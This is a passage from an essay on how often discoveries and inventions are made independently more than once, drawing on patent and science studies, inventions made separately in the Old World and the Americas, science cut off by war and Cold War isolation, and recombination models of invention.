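Counting later rejections gives a much higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners used about 14% of them to reject a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty. Many of these rejections concern one broad claim, which the applicant then narrows. Clancy adjusts for this using data from Frakes and Wasserman, who found that examiners rejected 56% of applications for lack of novelty at some point but only 32% failed in the end. If all the failures were due to lack of novelty, 57% of the novelty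 rejections were fatal (32/56), and at most 8% of patents (57% of 14%) had a full duplicate in the following decade.

Clancy does not put much weight on the 8%. It leaves out inventors who searched the patent files, found their idea and stopped, and it includes people who adapted a patent they had read but did not change it enough. A rule change gives some idea of how much ignorance contributes to duplication. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after eighteen months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues found that applications overlapping with pending ones then fell by 5 to 15%. Earlier publication therefore prevented some duplication, but most of the overlap continued even when applicants could have found the earlier application.

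Overlap is far more common where many engineers are working on the same problem. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied 14,510 US applications that companies had declared potentially essential to mobile-phone standards. They report that 5,347 of these, more than a third, had "blocking" relationships, in which an examiner cited one application as grounds for rejecting another. However, a blocking citation can concern a single claim, and it can mean that the later idea was obvious rather than identical.

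Many of these parallel inventions were probably not independent. The companies sent engineers to a meeting about every two months, where they discussed what the standard should do next. Any two applications had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blocking relationship. That chance roughly doubled if the companies filed both after the same meeting, and as much as tripled if inventors of both had attended. Kang and Bekkers conclude that people with the same training tend to produce the same solution when they receive the same information. Their data also fit other explanations. Engineers go to meetings about problems they are already working on, and they can pick up each other's ideas there. Kang and Bekkers acknowledge that they could not detect theft of ideas.

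### Would someone else have found it?

Most of these rates describe how often two people finish at about the same time, whereas the duplication claim is about whether anyone else would have made a discovery if the actual discoverer had not. Clancy connects the two with a simple calculation. Suppose that a scientist abandons an idea and that in each later year there is a chance *p* that someone else publishes it. The chance that it is still unfound after twenty years is

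(1 − *p*)^20

If *p* is 2 to 3% a year, an abandoned idea has a 54 to 67% chance of staying unfound for two decades. If the 2 to 3% is instead the risk over a two-year project, the yearly risk is about half as large, and the chance of the idea staying unfound rises to 74 to 82%. At 10% a year, which Clancy considers possible for important work, that chance falls to 12%.

The result depends heavily on the period the rate covers. Clancy treats 2 to 3% as the risk over a year or more, which suits Hagstrom's survey. But the 3% in Hill and Stein's data is the risk during the few months between deposit and release. If those months average four, the yearly chance is about 9%, and only 16% of abandoned structures would remain unsolved after twenty years. The data would then show that most discoveries have a backup, which is the opposite of what they first seemed to show.

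This second estimate is probably too favourable to the duplication claim. Rival teams may finish together because a new method or related result prompted them all to start at once, in which case a rival solution is less likely in other years. Some proteins also attract no rivals. Suppose a third of them have a 9% chance of a rival solution every four months and the rest have none. The average is still 3%, but two-thirds of the abandoned structures would never be solved. Clancy himself warns that the yearly chance may change over time and differ between ideas. A 3% average could therefore mean that nearly every missed discovery is made within a generation or that most are never made, depending on which problems attract other researchers.

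### Why famous inventions have so many duplicates

The highest rate comes from major inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked each for other inventors. He found multiple efforts for 105 of them (55%) and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). Neither figure changed clearly over time, and both were similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

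Some of the 105 involve people who never got anything to work. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a device like the transistor, which he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. Potter counts it because the mechanism could plausibly have worked. He also counts Wilhelm Ostwald's failed attempt to make ammonia at high pressure with a metal catalyst, a method that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later got to work. These cases show that other people had the idea, but making an invention work is often the difficult part.

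The 72 successes and near-successes are better evidence. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, for example, independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. But Schmookler's distinction between a class of inventions and a particular one still applies. Potter gives the steam turbine as a multiple, although Gustaf de Laval's turbine of 1882 was a different type from the one Charles Parsons invented in 1884. It is also uncertain whether the efforts were independent. Potter left out clear cases of copying, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he generally accepted historians' statements that two efforts were independent.

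| Study | Starting set | Share duplicated | Time between discoverers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 scientists | About 2.5% scooped per project | Length of a project |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 protein projects | 5% in a race | A few months |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms | 5.6% | Same calendar year |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 6.3 million patent applications | 0.02% | No fixed limit, but both must apply |
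| Cotropia and Schwartz | 1.4 million patents | 14%, or at most 8% by Clancy's estimate | About a decade |
| Potter | About 190 major inventions | 55%, or 38% with success or near-success | No fixed limit |

Important discoveries are duplicated more often, which explains part of the difference. Clancy reports that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, more highly cited scientists were also more likely to have been beaten to a discovery. Later patent applications conflicted with valuable patents more often than with worthless ones.

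However, citations come after a discovery, and a race might itself raise them by attracting attention. In *Competition and Quality in Science*, Hill and Stein therefore estimated how promising each protein looked beforehand, predicting its citations from facts such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already mentioned it. The most promising proteins were in races more than 10% of the time, and the least promising less than 6%. Scientists can see which work is likely to be rewarded, and more of them pursue it. In Hill and Stein's data, according to Clancy, the group of similar proteins with the most submissions received almost fifty times as many as the median group.

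A rise from 6% to 10% still leaves the rate far below Potter's 38%. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations, so it probably understates the effect of importance, and the inventions on Potter's list are more exceptional than any protein in the top group. Looser criteria and a longer time window also account for some of the remaining gap. A 3% chance every four months adds up to 37% over five years. It is a coincidence that this nearly equals Potter's figure, but a longer window can raise the rate this much without any change in people's inventiveness or the importance of their problems.

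Potter explains why so many inventors made the same inventions much as Lemley does. Once people understood electricity, for instance, several of them thought of using it to send signals, turn machines or make light. Others worked on the same problem, such as rusting steel, with similar materials and techniques, so they tended to find similar solutions. This explains duplication by recombination, which is plausible for many of his cases, but his rates do not test the explanation because he counted inventors, not components.

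Clancy expects that other people would usually have developed the main lines of science and technology if the original discoverers had not, but would rarely have supplied the same details. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will be working on them. Potter replies that his own list includes discoveries of that kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence, because he did not separate them from inventions that looked important from the start. Historical timelines also include only inventions that somebody made, so his list would omit an unpromising idea that everyone passed over, however important it might have become.

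## What separated communities discovered on their own

Comparing communities that had no contact with each other reveals some of the ideas people missed, since one community may have invented something the others didn't. It also gives the best evidence of independent invention, because people can't copy what they have never heard of.

### The Old World and the Americas

People reached the Americas from Siberia at least 15,000 years ago, and about 11,000 years ago the sea covered the land they had crossed. Small groups still crossed the Bering Strait after that, Norse sailors reached Newfoundland in about AD 1000, and Polynesians met South Americans about two centuries later. But American farming, cities and writing are all far older than the Norse and Polynesian voyages, and the peoples on either side of the Bering Strait were hunters and fishers who did not farm or write.

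The Spaniards who entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1519 found much that they recognised, including markets, temples, schools and officials who collected tribute. They found no carts, iron tools or alphabet.

| Invention | Old World | Americas | Doubts about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Near East, about 9000 BC | Mexico, about 8000 BC | None across the Atlantic |
| Cities | Mesopotamia, about 3500 BC | Peru, about 2600 BC | None across the Atlantic |
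| Writing | Mesopotamia and Egypt, 3400–3100 BC; China, by 1250 BC | Mexico, about 500 BC | Egypt may have got the idea from Mesopotamia |
| Sign for zero | Mesopotamia, by about 300 BC | Maya region, by the 4th century AD | India may have got it from Mesopotamia |
| Wheeled transport | About 3500 BC | None | One Old World origin or several |
| Iron smelting | Near East, common by about 1000 BC | None | Africa may have a separate origin |
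| Alphabet | Egypt or Sinai, about 1800 BC | None | Probably a single origin |

Farmers in Mexico domesticated squash and maize, and farmers in the Near East domesticated wheat and barley, so neither group got its crops from the other. Our species is about 300,000 years old, yet people with no contact began to farm within a few thousand years of each other. Climate is a likelier reason than shared knowledge, because the weather became warmer and steadier when the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which probably made crops more dependable in many places at once.

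People in Mexico and Central America invented writing independently, though before the twentieth century most scholars thought it had been invented only once, in Mesopotamia, and had spread from there. The oldest script from the region that scholars generally accept is Zapotec, from about 500 BC. A stone slab with unread signs, the Cascajal Block, may be four centuries older, but its date is uncertain because road builders found it in a pile of debris. The Maya script and cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of Mesopotamia, both mix signs for whole words with signs for syllables. The first Mesopotamian tablets are accounts, while early Mexican inscriptions mostly give dates and names. Large states seem to need records, but they can manage without writing. The Incas governed a large empire with no writing that anyone has identified, and kept their accounts on sets of knotted cords called quipus.

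Independence is less certain within the Old World. Egyptian writing appeared at about the same time as Mesopotamian writing, and its signs look and work differently, but an Egyptian could have invented it after hearing that foreigners put speech into signs. Kroeber called this kind of partial borrowing "stimulus diffusion". For example, in about 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, finished a script for his own language after seeing that English speakers had one. Stimulus diffusion is hard to rule out wherever two peoples traded.

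Both Babylonian and Maya scribes had a sign for an empty place in a number. In both notations, a digit's position determined its value, which made such a sign almost necessary, because without one a reader can't easily tell 25 from 205. Treating zero as a number in its own right was a further step. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with it in 628. No similar rules survive from the Americas, but any that existed may have been lost, since the Spaniards burned most Maya books.

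In the first millennium AD, potters in Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels and axles, but archaeologists have found no carts there. The usual explanation is that Mexicans had no oxen or horses to pull a cart, so a component was missing. This isn't wholly convincing, since a person can push a wheelbarrow. But an obvious-looking combination can go untried for a very long time, as Europeans had used carts for more than four thousand years and still made little or no use of wheelbarrows until about AD 1200.

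American smiths may have lacked iron only because they started later. In the Old World, about four thousand years passed between the first copper smelting, in about 5000 BC, and the widespread use of iron. Andean smiths began to smelt copper in the first millennium BC, so they had been doing so for at most 2,500 years when the Spaniards arrived. The absence of iron is therefore weak evidence that they would never have made it.

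The alphabet is a better candidate for a singleton, because people who could already write had ample time to invent it and did not. Speakers of a Semitic language in Sinai made the first one in about 1800 BC by adapting Egyptian signs to the consonants of their own language. The Greek, Latin, Hebrew and Arabic alphabets all descend from it. Korea's alphabet of 1443 has new letters, but scholars at the Korean court knew the alphabetic scripts of neighbouring peoples. Scribes in Mexico and Central America wrote for two thousand years without an alphabet, and its spread elsewhere, which Merton might have offered as an explanation, can't have kept them from inventing one. Egyptian scribes already had about two dozen signs for single consonants, which Maya scribes lacked, so the step to an alphabet may have been shorter in Egypt than elsewhere.

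### Why separated people find the same things

Scholars who compiled lists of multiple discoveries explained the duplication by a shared culture, but this hardly explains similar inventions on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The first Americans brought fire, stone tools, cordage and sewn clothes, but their descendants had to develop farming, cities and metalwork for themselves. Maya writing and cuneiform therefore have almost no recent components in common. Their similarity supports the claim that separate groups duplicate inventions, at least broad ones, and is evidence that people can reach the same invention from different components. It is still consistent with recombination, since the people on each side may have combined parts they had developed locally.

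Other causes must have led both sides to similar inventions. Rulers of large states everywhere have to keep track of goods and people. Clay, seeds and copper ore behave the same way on every continent. Human minds are also alike. People find it easier to divide words into syllables than into single consonants, which may be why separate inventors of writing repeatedly invented signs for syllables. Sequoyah did too, reusing some English letters as syllable signs.

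Archaeologists face the same problem with the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker trims a lump of stone into a domed shape and then strikes off one large flake whose outline the trimming has determined. People in Africa, Europe and western Asia were using it by about 300,000 years ago. Some archaeologists think migrants spread the technique, while others think several groups developed it separately. Those who favor separate development cite Nor Geghi in Armenia, where handaxes and Levallois tools lie together in deposits between 325,000 and 335,000 years old, as evidence that local toolmakers moved from one to the other. That is plausible, because shaping a handaxe requires much of the same skill. But by then handaxes were more than a million years old and widely shared, and stone breaks the same way everywhere. Even if several groups did invent the technique separately, their shared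 inheritance and material would explain it equally well.

### Science divided by war

Modern separations are much shorter but far better recorded, and they divide people who had recently been reading the same journals. When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of many international conferences until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the effects using papers from 160 leading journals. Harvard's library stamps show that a German chemistry journal that had taken 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

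After 1914, the share of citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to citations to research from the author's own country. Scientists kept citing older enemy work, which suggests that hostility did not cause the drop. Research topics on the two sides also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a method that treats words as related if they occur in similar contexts, so "manifold" is close to "topology". The similarity between a paper's title and the closest enemy title fell by about half a standard deviation, relative to titles from home. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the result, and papers from neutral countries did not diverge in this way.

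Separation removes the news that normally stops people from repeating a discovery, so by Merton's argument it should produce more multiples. But it also removes the recent results that prompt people to take up the same problem at the same time, which should make multiples rarer. The drift in titles suggests that recent news does a lot to keep scientists on the same subjects. It can't show that duplicates became rarer, because many of the similar titles before the war must have belonged to papers that followed up one another. Losing those follow-up papers would reduce the similarity even if true duplicates had increased.

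The effect on output is better evidence of whether scientists could replace what they had lost. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research (work that later ranked among the most cited) went to what became the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. Iaria and colleagues' estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' yearly output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Scientists in fields like biochemistry also introduced fewer new technical terms, and their small chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination almost disappeared. If they had rediscovered the missing enemy results, they could have published them, often without knowing they were duplicates. The fall in output suggests that rediscovery did not make up for the loss, at least within a decade or so.

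The war itself could have caused the fall, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths and fighting on home soil, left out chemists, and counted only papers in journals from the author's own side. The timing fits their explanation less well, because German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before by 1927, yet output had not recovered by 1930. It is also uncertain how much worse it was to depend on enemy research than on research from friendly foreign countries. In the main analysis, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14), though it is clearer with stricter controls and a slightly broader definition of frontier research.

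### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, date the separation from 1922 to 1992, though the Soviet government was stricter in some decades than in others. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of, among other things, saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively at home and in Russian.

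By the 1980s, American and Soviet mathematicians had very different specialities. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. Politics and money explain some of this. Statistics was a dangerous subject in the Soviet Union because it meant handling sensitive data, and there was little funding for computers. Borjas and Doran attribute much of the rest to who happened to work where. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow, and his student Vladimir Arnold founded the field of symplectic topology. The United States had no such pair, and its mathematicians did far less in those subjects than you would expect from their numbers. Similarly, nobody in the Soviet Union replicated the work on manifolds that developed around John Milnor at Princeton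 and Raoul Bott at Harvard.

When the barriers between Soviet and American science fell, Americans found Soviet results that were new to them. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, then told him that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on problems of that kind. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even Soviet papers from before the collapse received a share about 40% higher than the earlier trend predicted.

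Some of this ignorance was avoidable, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

Counting papers by field shows what mathematicians worked on, but not which results they lacked. Some important Soviet work had an American counterpart. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a way of making the best use of limited resources, after a plywood trust asked for help with its machines. George Dantzig developed it independently in 1947, with a different solution procedure, while working on planning for the US Air Force.

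Taken literally, Clancy's estimate of how many abandoned ideas stay unfound for twenty years implies that Americans lacked most Soviet discoveries, so opening the border should have brought a surge of new mathematics. Borjas and Doran found no evidence of a large increase. Americans whose work overlapped with the Soviets' produced less, and the immigrants' papers roughly made up the difference. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that Americans may have found them independently. Borjas and Doran explain the result by competition for jobs and journal space, which could have hidden any benefit from the new ideas.

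In both the ancient and the modern cases, broad solutions tend to recur, while particular theories and methods often do not. Several peoples invented writing, but apparently only one invented the alphabet without a model. Mathematicians in both countries arrived at linear programming by different procedures, and the schools of Moscow and Princeton had no equivalent in the other country. Part of this pattern arises because broad categories are easier to match, but wheeled transport is about as broad a category as writing, and the Americas did without it. As a more direct test, Clancy proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and looking for a comparable Western discovery for each. This would estimate how often important work was duplicated by people who had inherited the same mathematics up to 1922 but shared much less of what came after.

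## Theories and models of invention as recombination

If inventors make new things from components their culture supplies, people with the same components should often make the same things. Sociologists and economists argued this decades before anyone built a formal model of it. They disagreed about how much the individual inventor contributes under this theory, and the models show that components alone explain less than the early theorists hoped.

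### Ogburn, Gilfillan, Usher and Schumpeter

Ogburn published his theory in 1922, the same year he and Thomas published their list of multiples. He treated a society's tools, machines and techniques as a stock. People add to it by inventing and by borrowing from neighbouring societies. They also drop some items, but the knowledge of how to make a useful object usually outlasts the object, so the stock tends to grow. Every invention draws on this stock, and Ogburn thought a modern printing press might depend on thousands or even millions of earlier achievements. For this reason he thought the saying that necessity is the mother of invention was only half true. People in early societies needed reliable food and ways of keeping babies alive more urgently than people do now, but they lacked the earlier inventions required to meet those needs.

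Ogburn accepted that inventors are abler than average. But as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, he thought mental ability was nearly constant over time, so it could not explain why people invent more in one century than in another. He thought the size of the stock of existing inventions could explain this. He compared the stock's growth to compound interest, but expected it to come in jumps, because steam power led to many further inventions while most inventions lead to few. Individual psychology has a small role in this theory. The psychologist Floyd Allport's summary of the theory in *Social Change* (1924) lists individual psychology among the causes of inertia.

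Ogburn believed that people had probably invented the wheel only once, but its obvious forerunners, rolling logs and draught animals, did not seem to him enough to explain why. He supposed that other places lacked some further condition, and admitted that people call such unknown conditions chance. He may have been right, but a theory that can always assume an unidentified missing component is compatible with the absence of any invention.

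S. Colum Gilfillan, who worked with Ogburn and wrote a history of the ship, gave individual inventors an even smaller role. He held that an important invention is a long accumulation of small details with no definite beginning or end. Thousands of people changed the steamship's hull, boiler, engine and propeller, so on this view the question of who invented it has no answer. Small steps are easy, so one would expect several people to take each of them. But Gilfillan also estimated that an average of 176 years passed between the first idea of an invention and the first working machine or patent. If inventions come when the culture is ready, most of that time must have been spent waiting for components, but we can't tell from an average whether it was.

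Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian, thought that this kind of theory left out what happens in an inventor's mind. He divided each act of invention into four stages: someone perceives a problem, events or deliberate trials bring the necessary elements together, the person sees the solution, and a long critical revision makes it work. James Watt's improvement to the steam engine is an example. While repairing a model engine, Watt noticed how much steam it wasted. His experiments on heat supplied the elements of a solution, and in 1765 he realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel. He then needed about ten years, and another man's method of boring accurate cylinders, to produce an engine that customers would buy. Usher called his theory cumulative synthesis, because a major invention brings together many such acts. He differed from Ogburn mainly over the third stage.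 The elements can all be present without anyone seeing the solution, so Usher's theory allows for long delays that Ogburn's can explain only by a missing component.

In 1911, before any of these theories appeared, Joseph Schumpeter described economic development as carrying out "new combinations" of materials and productive forces. He listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry. He was writing about entrepreneurs, whom he distinguished from inventors, and said little about how people think of new machines. Later economists apply the phrase to ideas. For example, Songyuan Teng uses it to introduce the question of whether recombination crowds out fundamentally novel ideas, which makes sense only if some ideas are more than recombinations.

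### More combinations than anyone can test

The number of ways to choose *k* components from a stock of *n* is

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

A hundred components give 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic. He compared invention to an agricultural station crossing existing plants to get better ones. In his model, people combine two existing ideas and spend money on research to find out whether the result is any good. If it is, it can be paired with other ideas.

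The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the consequences by assuming that 1% of pairs succeed. The table continues the calculation, with people testing every new pair each round and fractions rounded down.

| Round | Components | Untested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
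| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

If each test cost a million dollars, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have covered 21 million tests, enough for every pair up to round 5 but only about one pair in seven in round 6. After that, progress depends on how many tests people can afford, and having more untested pairs makes no difference. Weitzman concludes that the limit to growth lies mainly in people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

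Until the tests run out, a stock that grows by pairing increases faster than Ogburn's compound interest. With compound interest, growth is proportional to the stock *M*. With pairs it is roughly proportional to *M*², and if *b* is the rate at which pairs succeed, then

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ / (1 − *b* *M*₀ *t*)

which becomes infinite at the finite time *t* = 1/(*b* *M*₀). *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) analyses a model with the same kind of feedback and offers it as an explanation of why early humans had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and changed them very slowly, whereas the variety of tools later exploded. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman got a similar curve from random tinkering, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports, and argued that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time.

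The shape of the curve is weak evidence for recombination, because a growing population of inventors would also produce faster and faster invention. The curve also fails to match the past hundred years, in which income per person in rich countries has grown at a steady rate. Weitzman can explain the steady rate by the limited number of combinations people can test. In 2021 the economist Charles Jones explained it in almost the opposite way. He assumed that people can examine every combination, but that better ones get rarer very quickly. If the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, about one in six is better than a technology one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in three million is better than a technology five standard deviations above it. As technology improves, the difficulty of finding something better offsets the increase in combinations, so growth stays steady.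 Both models fit the past century's growth, although they disagree about whether people can examine all the combinations.

Neither model explains how people choose what to try. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, thought that useless combinations never even enter an inventor's mind. That can't be quite true, since Edison tried thousands of filaments, but some strong filter must exist. The same essay calculates that 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations of all sizes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl conclude from similar arithmetic that artificial intelligence can't keep up with the growth in combinations forever. Their argument is sound for a machine that checks every combination, but people have never invented things that way.

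### Building circuits from one gate

In Weitzman's model, a combination either succeeds or fails, and the model does not specify what it is for. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) makes purpose central in *The structure of invention*, where he describes invention as linking a need with an effect that can satisfy it. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak (2004) had already tested part of this idea with a simulation in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*.

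The simulated inventions are logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. Most runs began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Arthur and Polak also gave the program a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. At each step the program wired together between two and twelve existing circuits at random and compared the result with the list. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit, or that did the same job with fewer components. The new circuit then became a component for later steps.

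After 250,000 steps, the most complex circuits included one that added two four-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak limited the list to needs they thought useful for building adders, a run produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 different functions of that size, so random wiring could not have found the right one directly. The program reached it by first making simpler circuits that met simpler needs.

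When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the short list of needs, the program failed to produce even a two-digit adder in a million steps. A full adder adds three single binary digits, and engineers chain full adders together to add longer numbers. The failure may be because a two-digit adder has far more possible tables of results. A full adder has three inputs and two outputs, so its complete table has 16 entries, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible tables. A two-digit adder's table has 48 entries, which gives about 281 trillion possible tables. The program does not draw all tables with equal probability, and it can build on partial successes, but the difference between the two numbers gives some idea of how much it helps to have the full adder as an intermediate goal.

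The NAND gate was available in both versions, and every adder can be made from NAND gates. The versions differed only in whether the full adder met one of the program's goals and was therefore kept. Arthur suggests a historical parallel in *An Experiment in Evolution*: engineers might not have developed radar without radio and the need for radio communication. The parallel is plausible, but the two people who chose the simulation's goals already understood how adders work. When they replaced the intermediate goals with random ones of the same size, the simulation did worse. If the same is true of human invention, a culture helps its inventors by handing down worthwhile problems as well as parts.

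According to Arthur, the same simple circuits appeared in every run, but in different orders, and the program often built the complicated ones from different parts. The complex needs that went unmet also differed from run to run. Since every run had the same starting components, needs and tests, chance alone was enough to produce these differences. Separated peoples showed a similar pattern, sharing broad solutions more often than particular ones.

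### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term *adjacent possible* for everything one step beyond what already exists. He first applied it to chemistry, where it consists of the molecules that a single reaction could make from those already present. In technology, it is what people could make in one step from the components at hand, and each invention brings new things within reach. In 1912, for example, engineers built an amplifier from the triode, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a larger current. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a steady wave, and the two helped make radio broadcasting possible. As Arthur explains in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, the triode could also serve as a switch, and engineers later combined such switches into the first electronic computers.

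The size of the adjacent possible depends on the size of a step. Arthur and Polak's program could join up to twelve circuits at once, so an enormous number of circuits were within one step, but most were far too unlikely to turn up. Arthur and Polak therefore prefer the term "adjacent probable".

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014), Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz modelled the idea mathematically with an urn of *N*₀ balls, each a different colour. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with *ρ* more balls of the same colour. If that colour has not been drawn before, they also add *ν* + 1 balls in colours new to the urn. The first rule makes familiar things more common, and the second lets one novelty make others possible.

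Suppose that *D* different colours have come up in *t* draws. Each of these used up one undrawn colour and added *ν* + 1 more, so *N*₀ + *νD* colours remain undrawn, with one ball each. The chance that the next colour is new is therefore

(*N*₀ + *νD*) / (*N*₀ + *ρt* + (*ν* + 1)*D*)

If *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, *D* eventually becomes small compared with *t*, and this chance approaches *νD*/(*ρt*). *D* then grows in proportion to *t*^(*ν*/*ρ*). With *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 2, for instance, seeing ten times as many colours takes a hundred times as many draws. Tria and colleagues found this kind of slowing growth in the words of books, the songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people gave to web pages. They also found that related novelties tended to cluster.

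The urn model is a good account of how one new thing leads to another, but it gives little support to the idea that invention is recombination. Balls are never combined in the model, and new colours come from outside the urn. Most of the data also concern small novelties, such as a listener's first encounter with a song that other people already knew.

### Why people with the same components duplicate one another

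These models can be used to work out when duplication should occur. Suppose two inventors choose independently, each trying combination *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The chance that both try the same combination is the sum of *p*ᵢ² over all combinations. If they choose at random among the triples from a hundred components, that chance is 1 in 161,700, so shared components alone rarely lead to duplication. If both are trying to meet the same need and know enough to rule out all but ten triples, the chance rises to 1 in 10. With twenty inventors working on the problem, each can expect about two others to make the same first attempt.

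Inventors' results become even more alike when their inventions must pass the same test. If only one of the ten triples works and all twenty inventors keep trying until they find it, they finish with the same invention, even if they began with different attempts. Shared needs also concentrate attempts on a few combinations, which may be one source of the high grades in Merton's list.

Separated people should duplicate simple inventions much more often than complicated ones, because a complicated invention is more likely to include a component that some of them don't know. Suppose that two people each know a hundred components and have eighty in common. The second person could make 64% of the pairs that the first could make, 51% of the triples, and about 10% of the combinations of ten.

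Multiple independent invention doesn't by itself show that invention is recombination. Inventors can also arrive at the same invention because they face the same world, just as two astronomers can independently see the same comet.

### Where components come from

If every invention requires earlier components, it is hard to see how people got the first ones, or how they could ever add one that can't be built from those they already have. The models don't address this problem. Arthur and Polak supplied theirs with the NAND gate, which engineers call universal because one can build any logic circuit from it. Given enough time, recombination could therefore meet every need on their list. Nobody knows whether the same is true of human needs and the components people have now.

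Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, replies that new building blocks for technology also come from newly discovered phenomena, which people sometimes capture using existing technologies. The triode is an example. In the 1880s Edison noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside a light bulb from the hot filament to a separate piece of metal. John Ambrose Fleming used this effect in 1904 to make a tube that lets current through in only one direction, and in 1906 Lee de Forest added a third electrode to make the triode. Edison needed earlier inventions, the light bulb and the vacuum pump, to observe the effect, but the effect itself was a natural phenomenon and not a combination of those inventions.

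Arthur and Polak acknowledge in a note that all technologies ultimately depend on harnessed phenomena. They argue that technology still creates itself, because people use existing technologies to harness phenomena. This solves the problem of the first components, since people could begin with sharp stones and fire. But it weakens the recombination claim, because an invention's components now include whatever its inventor has just learned from nature, as well as inherited technologies. How much this matters depends on how often important inventions need such a discovery, and Arthur and Polak say only "every so often."

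### When recombination explains nothing

Critics can also object that any novelty looks like a recombination if someone divides it finely enough. Ogburn divided the telegraph into electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, which were already familiar when inventors built it, and the sounder and the code, which seemed newer. He pointed out that even these had predecessors in the electric bell, the alphabet and older methods of signalling. A historian who already knows what was invented will always find some ancestor for each part.

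The circuit simulation suggests how serious the objection is. Every one of the 10^177,554 functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs is a recombination of NAND gates, so calling an adder a recombination doesn't distinguish it from all the useless circuits. The needs, the stepping stones and the order in which they appeared explain why the program produced an adder.

Recombination might not cover every kind of invention. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring a conceptual space and transforming one. A conceptual space is a structured way of thinking with its own rules, such as chess or tonal music. A composer explores the space of tonal music by writing a new piece within its rules, and transforms it by dropping the requirement of a home key, which allows music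 that the old rules did not. One of Boden's examples from science is August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Chemists had been describing carbon compounds as open chains, and his proposal opened up a new class of structures.

A defender of recombination can answer that Kekulé joined two old ideas, a chain and a closed loop. Boden's distinction doesn't refute this answer, which depends on whether "close the chain" was a move chemists already had. But it does show that the two sides need to specify both the components and the rules for joining them, without looking at the result. If the permitted moves include changing any rule, transformation becomes a kind of recombination by definition, and the claim is empty again.

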